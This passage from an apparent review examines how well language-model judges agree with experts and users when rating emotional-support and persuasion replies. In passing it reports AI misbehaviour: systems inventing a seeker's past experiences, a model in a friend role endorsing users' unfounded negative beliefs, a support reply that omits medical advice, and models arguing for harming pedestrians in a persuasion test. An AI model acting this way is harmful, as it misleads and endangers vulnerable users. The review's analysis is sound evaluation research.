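Rahman and colleagues report an ICC of 0.87 to 0.95 between TheraJudge and the human raters in their abstract, but their detailed results give 0.88 to 0.99 for consistency and 0.85 to 0.98 for absolute agreement. On safety, the best commercial model in their comparison had a consistency of 0.69, compared with 0.88 for TheraJudge.

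These figures are very high, but they describe agreement on each model's average score, not on single replies. The calculation follows Badawi and colleagues, who average each model's scores over all conversations and then compare the averages for nine models. If TheraJudge gave a bad reply a 5 and a good reply from the same model a 2, the two errors could cancel out. The ICC shows that TheraJudge can identify which models write better replies on average, but a revision loop depends on judging whether a particular reply is bad and whether the rewrite is better.

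The typical error (root mean square) is more relevant here. It was 0.82 points, compared with 0.96 for the same model after ordinary supervised training and 1.17 with no training. An error of 0.82 is still large for a system that has to decide whether to score a reply 3 or 4.

### Testing the gain

Rahman and colleagues tested TheraAgent on 267 seeker messages, chosen from 1,000 because their first replies were of low quality. A clinician rated the first and final replies without knowing which was which. The last column of this table gives Badawi and colleagues' human ratings for Llama 3.1 8B, the model that writes TheraAgent's replies, on conversations not selected for bad replies.

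| Quality | Before revision | After revision | Unselected Llama replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 3.77 | 4.17 | 4.07 |
| Informativeness | 3.94 | 4.57 | 4.51 |
| Relevance | 4.68 | 4.96 | 4.76 |
| Safety | 4.95 | 4.98 | 4.89 |
| Empathy | 3.97 | 4.54 | 4.36 |
| Helpfulness | 3.89 | 4.62 | 4.42 |
| Understanding | 4.63 | 4.97 | 4.78 |
| Average | 4.26 | 4.69 | 4.54 |

The average rose by 0.43 points, and every quality improved. But "low-quality" is an odd description of replies that averaged 4.26 before revision, and only 17.9% of the first ratings were 3 or less.

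Rahman and colleagues report that these low ratings rose by 2.45 points on average. (Their abstract describes them as responses below 3, but the results include ratings of exactly 3 and count each quality separately.) Since 0.179 × 2.45 = 0.44, the low ratings account for the entire average gain. They rose from about 2.2 to 4.7, while the other ratings stayed at about 4.7.

Some of the 2.45-point gain is almost certainly regression to the mean. A low rating partly reflects bad luck, such as an unusually weak reply or an unusually strict rating from the clinician. A new reply with a new rating is unlikely to be as unlucky, so it will usually score higher even if nobody criticised the old one. But regression should also lower the highest ratings and leave the whole sample's average unchanged. The higher ratings did not fall, so regression within the sample can't explain the rise from 4.26 to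 4.69.

How the researchers chose the sample might explain part of the 0.43-point gain. If they picked messages for which Llama happened to write a weak reply, asking Llama again should raise the average towards 4.54. A rise to 4.54 would account for 0.28 points, leaving 0.15 for the revision loop. This estimate is rough because the raters and prompts may differ between the two studies, and the 267 messages may be harder to answer than most. Having Llama write a second reply to the same messages without the critic's comments would have settled the question with little extra work.

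The most striking gain is in safety, where unsafe replies rose from 1.74 to 4.93, but the numbers behind it conflict. Rahman and colleagues report that 10.1% of first replies scored 3 or less for safety. Even if all of those scored 3 and every other reply scored 5, the average would be 4.80, not the reported 4.95. If 4.95 is right, only about four of the 267 replies can have scored as low as 1.74, and four successful repairs are not much evidence of a reliable safety system.

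The reported agreement among clinicians also adds little. Three clinicians agreed on 96% of ratings, but this counted only whether each rating was 1–2 or 3–5, and nearly all the replies passed. Three raters who each failed 1.3% of replies at random would also agree 96% of the time. Rahman and colleagues also report that at least two of the three clinicians agreed in every case, but this is inevitable with three raters and two categories.

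### Scores, comments or just more attempts?

TheraJudge scores the drafts, triggers the revisions and picks the final version. The clinician's ratings are separate from TheraJudge's, so this doesn't directly inflate the 4.69, but it makes the cause of the improvement unclear. The loop can produce eight rewrites, and using a decent judge to pick the best of nine versions would probably help even if the comments were useless.

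Rahman and colleagues removed components one at a time and had GPT-4o score the results.

| Removed | Loss of improvement |
|---|---|
| Evaluator | 0.21 |
| Coach | 0.14 |
| Critic and coach | 0.17 |

The version without the evaluator is the closest to revision without scores, because the critic and coach still comment and the therapist still rewrites. It lost more than the version without written comments. That suggests scoring and selection matter at least as much as criticism, though removing the evaluator also removes the information the coach uses. GPT-4o's scores may not match the clinician's, so the difference between 0.43 and 0.21 can't be treated as the effect of the comments. None of these versions is a plain rewrite with neither scores nor comments.

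Rahman and colleagues also found that using Llama as the writer worked better than using Qwen for everything. They suggest that separating the writer from the evaluator reduces bias. That may be true, but the improvement could also come from Llama being a better writer. In Badawi and colleagues' human ratings, Llama scored 4.54 and Qwen2.5 7B scored 4.20.

### MindTailor: three critics, two changes

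Han, Cho and Bak (2026), in *MindTailor*, use written comments without any score inside the loop. Their system replies to a Reddit post from someone in distress. It finds up to five relevant earlier posts by the same person, summarises the person's background and needs, and writes a draft. Three critics then comment, each prompted with a different school of counselling:

- cognitive reframing, which looks for other ways to see the situation
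- unconditional positive regard, which stresses acceptance without judgement
- solution-focused counselling, which looks for practical steps

Each critic also comments on general matters such as tone. Another prompt picks at most two of the suggestions, prioritizing safety and then missing empathy, and the writer makes those changes. After four rounds, the system sends the latest version.

Five psychology graduates rated replies to 100 posts. In a separate study, 50 people supplied some of their own social media posts, described a current problem, and rated the replies to it. This second study is especially valuable because the raters were the people the replies addressed. All four systems used Qwen2.5 14B. A lower rank is better.

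| System | Experts' score | Experts' rank | Seekers' score | Seekers' rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt with post history | 3.31 | 3.26 | 3.22 | 2.96 |
| MentalAgora (counsellor models debate) | 3.58 | 2.14 | 3.42 | 2.58 |
| Kim and colleagues' value-based system | 3.57 | 2.48 | 3.50 | 2.42 |
| MindTailor | 3.81 | 2.12 | 3.72 | 2.04 |

MindTailor has the best average on every measure, but its lead in the experts' ranking is negligible. Its lead over Kim and colleagues' system in the seekers' ranking could be due to chance, since there were only 50 seekers. The two stronger rivals also were not given the earlier posts, so MindTailor's lead over them may come from the extra information rather than the criticism.

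One published example, which Han and colleagues paraphrased for privacy, shows what can go wrong. A seeker with a physically demanding job is exhausted after work, skips lunch because medication suppresses their hunger, and is taking less of the medication than prescribed. The two rival systems, which lack the seeker's post history, suggest talking to a doctor. MindTailor, which has found earlier posts about a fear of medication, praises the seeker's "thoughtful, cautious approach" and suggests almonds and cooling breaks. Even with three critics and a rule that puts safety first, its reply doesn't mention talking to a doctor. The reply is more personal than the other two, but a doctor might reasonably prefer their generic advice.

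### How much criticism to use

Neither human study compared MindTailor with and without revision. Han and colleagues used GPT-4o mini for that comparison, having it compare pairs of replies and also score each reply from 1 to 5. The final column is calculated from the published scores and leaves out personalisation.

| Version | Full system preferred | Average score | Without personalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
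| Draft only | 76.8% | 4.15 | 4.07 |
| One critic instead of three | 56.7% | 4.09 | 4.11 |
| Two suggestions picked at random | 54.0% | 4.07 | 4.08 |
| All suggestions applied | 62.5% | 3.97 | 3.96 |
| Full system | | 4.21 | 4.15 |

The unrevised draft does worst against the full system in the comparisons, but its score is only 0.06 points lower, and nearly all of that gap comes from helpfulness. Applying every suggestion gives a lower score than not revising at all. Han and colleagues describe the comparisons and the scores as consistent, but the two methods give opposite results on whether applying every suggestion is better than not revising.

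The personalisation scores are also strange, because they fall from 4.41 to about 4.0 when one part of the background summary is missing, but only to 4.27 when the whole summary and the revision stage are missing. Excluding these scores changes the order of the middle rows but not the main result. Applying two suggestions at a time works better than applying all of them, perhaps because trying to fix everything makes a reply lose focus.

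Using critics from three schools of counselling seems less important. GPT-4o mini preferred the full system to one without the reframing critic in 51.5% of comparisons, to one without the solution-focused critic in 51.9%, and to one without the positive-regard critic in 59.3%. It preferred the full system to one with only the positive-regard critic by just 55% to 45%, so that critic alone could probably provide most of the benefit with a third of the comments.

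### Does the judge agree with the experts?

Han and colleagues checked three model judges against the experts. They turned the experts' ratings into pairwise verdicts in two ways, by average score and by overall ranking.

| Agreement with the experts' | GLM-4.5 Air | GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| average scores, counting ties | 69% | 64% | 60% |
| average scores, leaving out ties | 77% | 74% | 70% |
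| rankings, counting ties | 63% | 57% | 49% |
| rankings, leaving out ties | 69% | 66% | 58% |

GLM-4.5 Air had the highest agreement, 69% with ties and 77% without, but GPT-4o mini judged all the tests of MindTailor's components. Agreement is also lower for the rankings, which are closer to what the judges had to decide. Experts gave MindTailor an average rank of 2.12 out of 4, which means they placed it above a given rival about 63% of the time. A judge that always picked MindTailor would therefore match their rankings just as often, only slightly less than GPT-4o mini (66%) and more than DeepSeek (58%).

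The three judges agreed with one another in 82% to 91% of comparisons without ties, so they seem to share preferences that the experts don't. The difference is clearest in the comparison of MindTailor with MentalAgora, where the judges preferred MindTailor 75% to 85% of the time and the experts ranked the two almost equally. The seekers also favoured MindTailor, but less strongly than the judges.

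The experts' ratings are not very reliable either. Their first ratings agreed so poorly that Han and colleagues refined the rubric and had some of the experts rate the disputed items again. The final intraclass correlation was 0.645 for the average of all five experts, which implies only about 0.27 for a single expert. Some of the judges' apparent errors therefore probably come from noise in the human ratings.

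### Revision in persuasion

There is much less evidence for persuasion. ICL-AIF comes closest to a conversational test, but its critic comments only after the negotiation ends. Fu and colleagues found that sellers who got better prices over several games also failed more often to reach a deal, and that their messages grew longer. When Deng and colleagues tried the method on buyers, the average share of the available discount rose from 0.16 to 0.19, but the deal rate fell from 38% to 36%, a difference of four conversations. Ask-an-Expert, which gives advice before every message, reached a 0.26 share and a 45% deal rate. These results fit Deng and colleagues' suggestion that comments on a whole conversation can't help a buyer adjust as the seller responds.

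*ARGUS* (2026) revises text in a loop much like TheraAgent's. A language model scores a persuasive text on persuasiveness, coherence, factual accuracy, fit with the audience's values and rhetorical balance. If the overall score is too low, the system finds the weakest qualities and writes instructions for fixing them. It keeps the best version in case a revision makes the text worse. But ARGUS writes single arguments rather than dialogue, so no reader responds between drafts, and a revision can raise the persuasiveness score without bringing anyone closer to changing their mind.

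## Agreement with people on emotional support

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, by Aakriti Kumar and colleagues, provides the best evidence that rating critics can match experts. They took 50 conversations from each of four datasets, in which one side describes a personal problem and a human supporter tries to help. Each dataset has its own framework, or list of questions about the supporter's replies, and together the frameworks cover 21 qualities.

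| Framework | Conversations | Qualities | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic Dialogues | short chats between crowd workers | 3 | 1 to 5 |
| EPITOME | a Reddit post and one reply | 3 | 0 to 2 |
| Perceived Empathy | a personal story and one written reply | 9 | 1 to 7 |
| Lend an Ear | four-minute chats about a problem at work | 6 | 1 to 5 |

Three communication experts, all co-authors of the paper, rated every conversation. Two are senior professors and the third trained with one of them. The crowd ratings came from the original datasets, except for Lend an Ear, where the researchers collected their own. The main critic was Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper measures agreement with quadratically weighted kappa, so one-point differences lower the score only slightly.

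| Comparison | Median kappa over the 21 qualities |
|---|---|
| One expert and another | 0.58 |
| Gemini and the experts | 0.60 |
| Crowd workers and the experts | 0.33 |

(The paper's discussion gives 0.20 for the crowd, but its detailed results support 0.33.)

Gemini's ratings matched the experts' ratings about as closely as the experts' matched each other, and much more closely than the crowd workers' did. But both comparisons somewhat favour Gemini. Kumar and colleagues compared it with the median of the three experts' ratings, which smooths out each expert's quirks and is therefore easier to agree with than any single expert. A fairer test would also compare each expert with the other two. Gemini's prompt also included a long guide to empathic communication and three example conversations with expert scores. The crowd workers had much less guidance. For example, those who rated the Reddit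 replies had up to an hour of training.

The paper's supplement gives less favourable results, reported separately for three models. The median kappa calculated from them is 0.53 for Gemini, 0.52 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.40 for GPT-4o. On unsolicited advice, Gemini's kappa is 0.66 in the main results and 0.47 in the supplement. All three models still beat the crowd's 0.33, but "near-expert" seems generous for GPT-4o.

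### Which qualities are easy to judge

The medians hide large differences between qualities.

| Quality | Between experts | Gemini and experts | Crowd and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Exploring the seeker's experiences | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Encouraging elaboration | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Unsolicited advice | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Effort put into the reply | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
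| Dismissing emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Demonstrating understanding | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Validating emotions | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Interpretations | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |

Advice and questions are explicit, so raters mostly just have to notice them. "Interpretations", EPITOME's term for communicating an understanding of what the seeker feels, are much harder to identify. For example, one Reddit reply says "Being alone is difficult" and mentions reconnecting with an old friend. The experts rated the sentence about being alone as a weak interpretation, while a crowd worker rated the mention of the old friend as a strong one.

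Kumar and colleagues explain the pattern by noting that raters can't see a supporter's intentions in a transcript, so they have to guess when a question depends on them. This is probably right for interpretations, but two qualities don't fit. Effort is as invisible as intention, yet the experts agreed on it fairly well, perhaps because a long, detailed reply looks like hard work. The question about demonstrating understanding is specifically about paraphrasing, which is visible, yet agreement was low. Raters may have disagreed about whether a given paraphrase showed any understanding. Agreement seems to depend on whether the text contains a clue that everyone reads the same way. Such a clue can be misleading, because raters who judge effort by length will also mistake padding for effort.

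Gemini's 0.59 on interpretations also calls for caution, because two of the three pairs of experts agreed at only 0.26 and 0.29. When experts disagree that much, their median is a compromise, and matching it doesn't show that Gemini was right.

Across the 21 qualities, Gemini tended to agree more with the experts where the experts agreed more with each other (a correlation of 0.67). For the crowd, the same correlation was 0.17. Researchers can therefore guess where a critic will do poorly by first having a few experts rate a small sample.

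The method would have missed the most worrying failure in the table, which was in judging whether a supporter dismissed the seeker's emotions. The experts agreed moderately well with each other on this (kappa of 0.49), but Gemini's agreement with them was only 0.17. In the supplement, none of the three models got above 0.14, with or without step-by-step reasoning. Dismissive replies may be rare in the sample, which tends to lower kappa, but the experts reached their higher agreement on the same conversations.

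Dismissal is easy to miss when a reply sounds friendly, as in one supporter's "Yea, we all wish things were different." The experts thought this treated a personal trouble as something everyone has, but four crowd workers gave it four different labels: validating emotions, encouraging elaboration, demonstrating understanding and dismissing emotions. A critic that relies on tone would probably not flag the reply.

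The 21 qualities also overlap. Six of the nine Perceived Empathy questions are about whether the reply would make the seeker feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for or seen. The experts' other ratings predict over 90% of the variation in eight of that framework's nine qualities and in all three of the Empathetic Dialogues qualities. The medians therefore count something like general warmth several times.

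Kumar and colleagues also tried F1, the measure Deng and colleagues used to validate PPDPP's goal critic. To calculate a binary F1 from a seven-point scale, a researcher has to choose which scores count as "yes". When the crowd and one expert rated whether a reply would make the seeker feel accepted, the F1 between them ranged from 45 to 94.7 depending only on that choice. The kappa between the crowd and the experts on this quality was 0.18.

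### When nearly every reply scores well

People wrote all the supporters' replies in Kumar and colleagues' sample, and for three of the datasets the researchers chose conversations with high, middling and low crowd ratings. Critics in published systems mostly judge replies written by language models. These replies are nearly always fluent and polite, so there are fewer clear differences between them for a critic and a person to agree on.

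In *ES-MemEval*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether support systems can use what a seeker told them in earlier conversations. GPT-4o played the seeker and then scored each dialogue from 1 to 5 on memory, personalisation and emotional support. The researchers checked GPT-4o's scores against human ratings on a sample of 30 dialogues, for two versions of Mistral 24B.

| What Mistral could read | Identical scores | Average difference | Weighted kappa |
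|---|---|---|---|
| The seeker's full history | 70% | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| The most relevant past sessions | 86.7% | 0.17 | 0.19 |

GPT-4o matched people more often on the second version, yet kappa was much lower. Chen and colleagues attribute the lower kappa to a ceiling effect, since people gave nearly every dialogue the top score. Suppose a critic and a person each give 27 fives and three fours, and only one dialogue gets a four from both. Their scores match on 26 of 30 dialogues, or 86.7%, but kappa is only 0.26.

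The low kappa therefore doesn't prove that GPT-4o is a bad critic of these dialogues. But the sample contained hardly any distinctions to capture, so the high rate of identical scores doesn't show that GPT-4o captures "meaningful distinctions", as Chen and colleagues also argue it does. GPT-4o did much better on the benchmark's summaries and factual questions, with kappas from 0.60 to 0.78. Answers to those tasks varied more in quality, and GPT-4o had a reference answer to compare them with.

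The ceiling also affects the benchmark's main results. GPT-4o gave its own dialogues a perfect 5.00 on all three qualities whenever the system could read the seeker's history. A separate check, with Mistral as the judge, found that the same system's replies reflected only 35% to 38% of the most relevant facts about the seeker. That seems low for a system with a perfect memory score, even though a good supporter needn't mention every relevant fact.

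Systems with no access to the history should have scored very low on memory, but GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 2.95, compared with 1.84 for GPT-4o. Chen and colleagues attribute such scores to systems making up plausible experiences for the seeker, which would mean the critic gave credit for false memories.

In *EmplifAI*, She, Pereira and colleagues (2026) collected Japanese dialogues between patients with chronic illnesses and supporters, and had several models write new ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 100 dialogues per model on seven qualities, and three crowd workers rated each dialogue on the same 1 to 5 scales. For two of the qualities, the human ratings show what a perfect score from Gemini can hide.

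| Model | Empathy: Gemini | Empathy: people | Sense of security: Gemini | Sense of security: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3-pro | 5.00 | 4.03 | 5.00 | 3.87 |
| DeepSeek (32B version) | 4.25 | 4.04 | 4.27 | 3.99 |
| LLM-jp, fine-tuned | 2.47 | 3.27 | 2.60 | 2.99 |
| Swallow, fine-tuned | 2.30 | 3.16 | 2.20 | 2.82 |

Gemini scored the strongest model higher than people did and the two weakest lower, so it exaggerated the differences between them. It also rated o3-pro well above DeepSeek, while people found the two equally empathetic and DeepSeek's replies slightly more reassuring.

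Within each model's 100 dialogues, Gemini's scores correlated with people's at 0.37 to 0.79 for DeepSeek, LLM-jp and Swallow. For o3-pro, the correlations ranged from −0.04 to 0.16 on four qualities and could not be calculated on the other three, because Gemini gave every dialogue a 5. Agreement on the weaker models may be overstated, since dialogues in the wrong format automatically got the lowest score.

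The researchers then read the dialogues where Gemini and people differed most. Gemini had given higher scores for politeness, accuracy and constructive suggestions, while people cared more about whether the supporter acknowledged the patient's pain without pressuring them. In one dialogue, o3-pro pointed out the patient's mistake and added that it wasn't too late to correct it. This reply was accurate and constructive, but a patient who already feels guilty might take it badly.

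Kim and colleagues also found their critic, GPT-4o mini, too lenient. When it scored how well conversations reinforced the seeker's values, most got a 4 or a 5, so they switched to pairwise comparisons. These separated the systems better, but the critic preferred a rival system, trained on the counselling dataset Psych8k, to theirs in 62% of comparisons on the supporter's contribution. The rival wrote about 73 words per turn, against 20 to 25 for most others, and the therapists on the team concluded that the critic was biased towards it. Across the qualities they checked, GPT-4o mini's correlation with the therapists ranged from 0.198 to 0.778, so a single figure for its accuracy would mean very little.

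### Consistent and wrong

She and her colleagues suggest that a critic should be more capable than the models it judges, but this may not be enough. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) had four critics from 2026 score counselling sessions that models had written in 2024, and all four were far too generous overall.

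The study used 18 simulated sessions in Japanese, each with ten exchanges about a problem at work. GPT-4 Turbo played the counsellor in 12 sessions, six with a minimal instruction and six with a structured prompt that required two reflections before every question. Claude 3 Opus played the counsellor in the other six, also with the structured prompt.

Fifteen counselling experts rated the sessions from 1 to 5, with eight to ten experts per session. They rated overall quality, empathy, partnership and two skills from motivational interviewing, a method that helps people find their own reasons to change. The two skills are drawing out those reasons ("cultivating change talk") and responding well when the client argues for staying the same ("softening sustain talk"). Each critic scored every session three times.

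The critics' scores for the more specific qualities were mostly consistent from run to run. The intraclass correlation between single runs was 0.90 to 0.95 for partnership and 0.84 to 0.93 for empathy, compared with 0.51 to 0.82 for overall quality. The critics scored overall quality higher than the experts did, on average by 1.17 points for Claude Opus 4.8, 1.37 for Anthropic's Fable 5, 1.53 for GPT-5.5 and 1.93 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. These are very large errors on a five-point scale, and running the critics again would not have revealed them.

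Three of the four critics also misjudged which counsellor was better, which a constant error in their scores would not have caused. The next table compares the two versions of GPT-4 Turbo. Its last two columns are averages calculated from the published scores for empathy, partnership and cultivating change talk.

| Rater | Overall: minimal | Overall: structured | Three qualities: minimal | Three qualities: structured |
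|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2.39 | 3.22 | 2.27 | 3.25 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.61 | 4.14 | 3.17 | 4.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.72 | 4.92 | 2.27 | 4.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.03 | 3.97 | 2.35 | 3.36 |
| Fable 5 | 4.44 | 3.97 | 2.30 | 3.78 |

The experts clearly preferred the structured prompt. GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 scored the minimal prompt about half a point higher overall, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored it negligibly higher. But on the three specific qualities, all four critics agreed with the experts about which version was better, and Claude Opus 4.8 was within about 0.1 points of them. The critics gave the minimal counsellor low scores for partnership and empathy, but this did little to lower its overall score. Researchers using critics like these would do better to average several specific scores than to ask for an overall one.

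The critics' written reasons fit this explanation. They often listed a respectful tone, an orderly structure and quick progress to a plan as strengths. The experts complained about directive advice and shallow reflection of feelings, much as the crowd workers did in the study by She and colleagues.

Identical scores across repeated runs can be a bad sign. GPT-5.5 gave all 12 structured sessions a 4 for empathy on all three runs, so its empathy scores could not distinguish those sessions.

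Some of the gap may come from the study's design. Experts read the three sessions for each client together, which probably made the differences between counsellors stand out, while the critics scored one session at a time. The experts also disagreed a lot with each other. For most qualities, the reliability of one expert's rating was only 0.20 to 0.26, although the standard formula gives 0.69 to 0.76 for the average of nine experts' ratings. For softening sustain talk, the reliability was 0.03 for one expert and would be only about 0.2 for the average of nine. The simulated clients rarely resisted, so the counsellor had little to soften, but all four critics still gave average scores of 4 or more for this skill.

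Agreement between different critics is not a safe sign of accuracy either. In *Who Is Your Ideal Companion?*, Zhou, Guan and Zhang (2026) had language models talk to each other as friends or couples, with some prompted to act anxious or emotionally distant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 judged the conversations, and four volunteers rated a sample of 192. Kendall's W, which measures how closely several raters agree in ranking the same items, was 0.971 for the two critics and 0.579 for the four people.

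These two figures aren't directly comparable, because random rankings would average a W of 0.5 with two raters and 0.25 with four. Converting them to the average rank correlation between pairs of raters gives 0.94 and 0.44, which is still a big difference. The critics agreed much more on the ranking than on the scores. In one setting, one critic scored an emotionally distant version of DeepSeek at 2.3 for responsiveness, and the other scored it at 3.5.

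The volunteers placed Gemini 2.5 Pro first and the distant DeepSeek last among six systems, which fits the critics' general finding that distant models make worse companions. But Zhou and colleagues note that the human and automatic rankings differed in other respects. Two critics with similar training may share preferences, as the three judges in the MindTailor study seemed to, in which case a second one adds little information. The four volunteers also ranked the systems differently from one another, so no critic could closely match all of them.

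### Whose judgement should a critic match?

Even a critic that matched the experts perfectly might misjudge how the seeker felt. Kim and colleagues tested this more directly than most studies by having GPT-4o mini read ESConv conversations and predict, on a scale from 1 to 5, how strong the seeker's negative emotion was afterwards. The predictions correlated at 0.345 with the seekers' own ratings, so they account for only about 12% of the variation in those ratings.

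Part of the problem is that ESConv favoured conversations in which distress fell. No seeker who started at a distress level of 5 was still there at the end, and with so few failures there was less variation to predict. The text also doesn't fully show how a seeker feels. Someone who types "Thank you" may be relieved or may just want to leave politely. An emotion classifier that Kim and colleagues used gave a polite "Thank you" 0.758 for positivity, and only 0.583 to a message in which a seeker admitted that change would be hard but seemed much more committed to it.

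Human experts may not do much better at judging how supported people feel. In Kumar and colleagues' study, the people seeking support rated 50 replies for how understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for and seen they felt. The experts' median kappa with these ratings was 0.11, while the crowd's was 0.33. This might suggest that a critic meant to predict such feelings should copy the crowd's ratings.

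Kumar and colleagues warn against reading too much into this result. Seekers mostly gave scores from 5 to 7, perhaps out of politeness, and the crowd gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 qualities. Two groups that both give high scores will have a higher kappa than a generous group and a strict one, even if neither can tell which replies helped most. A rank correlation would have shown whether the experts put the replies in the wrong order or just used lower numbers.

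Seekers' approval can also mislead, because a reply can be comforting and still encourage someone to believe the worst. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) separates three things a supportive reply can do. Suppose a seeker writes that a friend hasn't answered for a week and obviously doesn't care.

- "No wonder you're hurt" **soothes** the seeker.
- "Could she be having a bad week herself?" **reframes** the situation.
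- "She clearly has no respect for you" **endorses** the seeker's interpretation, although nobody in the conversation knows whether it is true.

The researchers had GPT-5.6 answer 2,991 Reddit posts three times, once with no role, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5 then rated the replies. Both roles made GPT-5.6 more soothing. Compared with no role, the friend role also made it endorse more and reframe less, while the therapist role did the opposite.

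Two annotators from a university's professional counselling programme rated 60 of the replies to check the critics' scores. Another 94 adults, recruited on the crowdwork site Prolific, rated 90 replies, including those 60, with about three ratings per reply. The agreement figures are weighted kappas.

| Raters | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trained annotator and the other | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
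| Qwen and the annotators' average | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Claude and the annotators' average | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Lay average and the annotators' average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

Both annotators marked 30 instances of endorsing behaviour, and a majority of lay raters caught only 18 of them. The lay raters also found the three versions almost equally helpful, scoring them 2.73 out of 4 with no role, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist. A developer relying on helpfulness ratings would have no reason to avoid the friend version.

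The 60% figure is weaker evidence than it seems that lay raters are especially poor at recognizing endorsement. It is based on 30 cases, with a 95% interval of 42% to 75%, and lay raters recognized only 67% of reframing. The stronger evidence is that individual lay raters hardly agreed with each other about endorsement, with an intraclass correlation of 0.08, compared with 0.29 for soothing and 0.27 for reframing. The trained annotators also struggled, with a kappa of 0.40 among themselves, about the same as the kappa between their average and the lay average.

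Both critics seem to have agreed with the annotators better than the annotators agreed with each other. But this is again a comparison with an average, and Chi and colleagues say it doesn't make the critics better than the annotators. They also picked replies to which Qwen had given a wide range of endorsement scores, which makes a high kappa easier to reach. Claude did just as well, so the selection probably didn't favour Qwen in particular.

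The title also slightly overstates the findings. The lay raters were not the users but people reading about others' problems, and Chi and colleagues did not measure whether endorsement left anyone worse off. Sometimes the friend really is being cruel, and a supporter who keeps suggesting innocent explanations would not help.

Still, the study makes it hard to defend a single human standard for emotional support. A critic meant to predict whether a reply comforted someone should be compared with that person's own rating, even if the rating is flawed. Seekers are the wrong judges for a critic meant to catch endorsement or dismissal, because they may well like a reply that takes their side. That critic should be compared with clinically trained raters, and with more than two of them, because they often disagree. Untrained crowd workers are a poor substitute for clinicians and, since their agreement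 with seekers is only 0.33, not a very good substitute for seekers either.

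## Agreement with people on persuasion

How well a critic agrees with people about persuasion depends on what it has to judge. Models are fairly good at recognising attempts to persuade. They are about as good as an ordinary reader at guessing which of two arguments most readers will prefer. They do only a little better than chance at judging whether a reply changed a particular person's mind.

### Is the message trying to persuade?

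Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, measured how readily language models will argue for false or harmful claims. They count a message as an attempt to persuade if it appears meant to shape, reinforce or change someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions, whether or not it works. Their critic, GPT-4o, reads the whole conversation but labels only the persuader's latest message.

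In one conversation, GPT-4o mini plays a persuader who has to argue for hitting random pedestrians with a wrench. It concedes that violence solves nothing but suggests that a shock could wake people up. The critic labels this an attempt to persuade, which seems clearly right even though the argument would convince hardly anyone.

To check the critic, three researchers labelled a sample of messages and took the majority vote as correct. They first practised together and agreed on how to treat borderline cases. Nearly every message in the data was an attempt to persuade, so Kowal and colleagues made the sample more balanced by drawing, where possible, one attempt and one non-attempt for each combination of model, turn and type of topic. They left out flat refusals, which are too easy to label. The last column of the table below gives Fleiss' kappa.

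| Topic | Critic and majority, raw | Critic and majority, kappa | Among the researchers, kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless facts | 79% | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Harmless opinions | 100% | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Controversial issues | 81% | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Plainly harmful acts | 77% | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| All | 84% | 0.66 | 0.57 |

An overall kappa of 0.66 is good for this field, and the balanced sample makes it more believable, but the results by topic are less reassuring. On plainly harmful acts, where the critic's reliability matters most in a safety test, the researchers agreed well with each other, but the critic agreed with them noticeably less. On harmless facts, the researchers hardly agreed at all, perhaps because explaining a fact looks much like arguing for it.

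Kowal and colleagues also had five models label the same conversations. On the harmful topics, the share of GPT-4o's opening messages labeled as attempts to persuade ranged from 56% to 65% depending on the labeling model, or from 57% to 74% when Gemini 2.5 Pro played the persuadee. The choice of critic therefore changes the figure somewhat, but all five critics found that GPT-4o often tries to persuade.

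The critic did much worse when it had to judge how persuasive a message was meant to be. Kowal and colleagues told a model how strongly to persuade, had the critic guess the level from the text, and counted exact matches. With GPT-4o as the writer, accuracy fell from 86% on the coarsest scale to 2% on a scale with 100 levels, where the critic kept choosing certain numbers, such as 85. Some of the errors come from the writer, since nobody can write an argument of strength 63 that is recognisably different from one of strength 64. Exact matching also counts a near miss as a complete failure. Still, a difference of a few points on a long persuasion scale is probably not meaningful.

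### Which argument do readers prefer?

*STATe-of-Thoughts* (Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes arguments by searching through combinations of subtopics and rhetorical structures. The system wrote 5,000 arguments for a ban on single-use plastics, and GPT-5 mini ranked them by comparing 50,000 pairs. To test whether people agree with GPT-5 mini's judgments, the researchers had 288 crowd workers each pick the more persuasive argument in ten pairs. The workers were given 50 different pairs in all, and about 58 people judged each one.

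GPT-5 mini picked the same argument as the majority in 72% of pairs, while any two people agreed only 56% of the time. The majority of 58 people is a far steadier target than one person, so this gap doesn't show that the model predicts people much better than they predict each other.

If 65% of readers prefer argument A, each reader has a 65% chance of siding with the majority, but two readers picked at random agree only about 54% of the time (both choose A in 0.65 × 0.65 = 42% of cases and both choose B in 0.35 × 0.35 = 12%). In the actual study, the average reader also sided with the majority 65% of the time. Comparing GPT-5 mini's 72% with that figure cuts the model's lead from 16 points to 7. With only 50 pairs, the 95% interval for the 72% runs from about 58% to 83%, so the lead could easily be due to chance.

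Bamberger and colleagues rely mainly on a leave-one-out comparison. They remove one reader, then count how many of the remaining readers agree with that reader's choice and how many agree with GPT-5 mini's. In 84% of comparisons, at least as many readers agreed with the model as with the removed reader.

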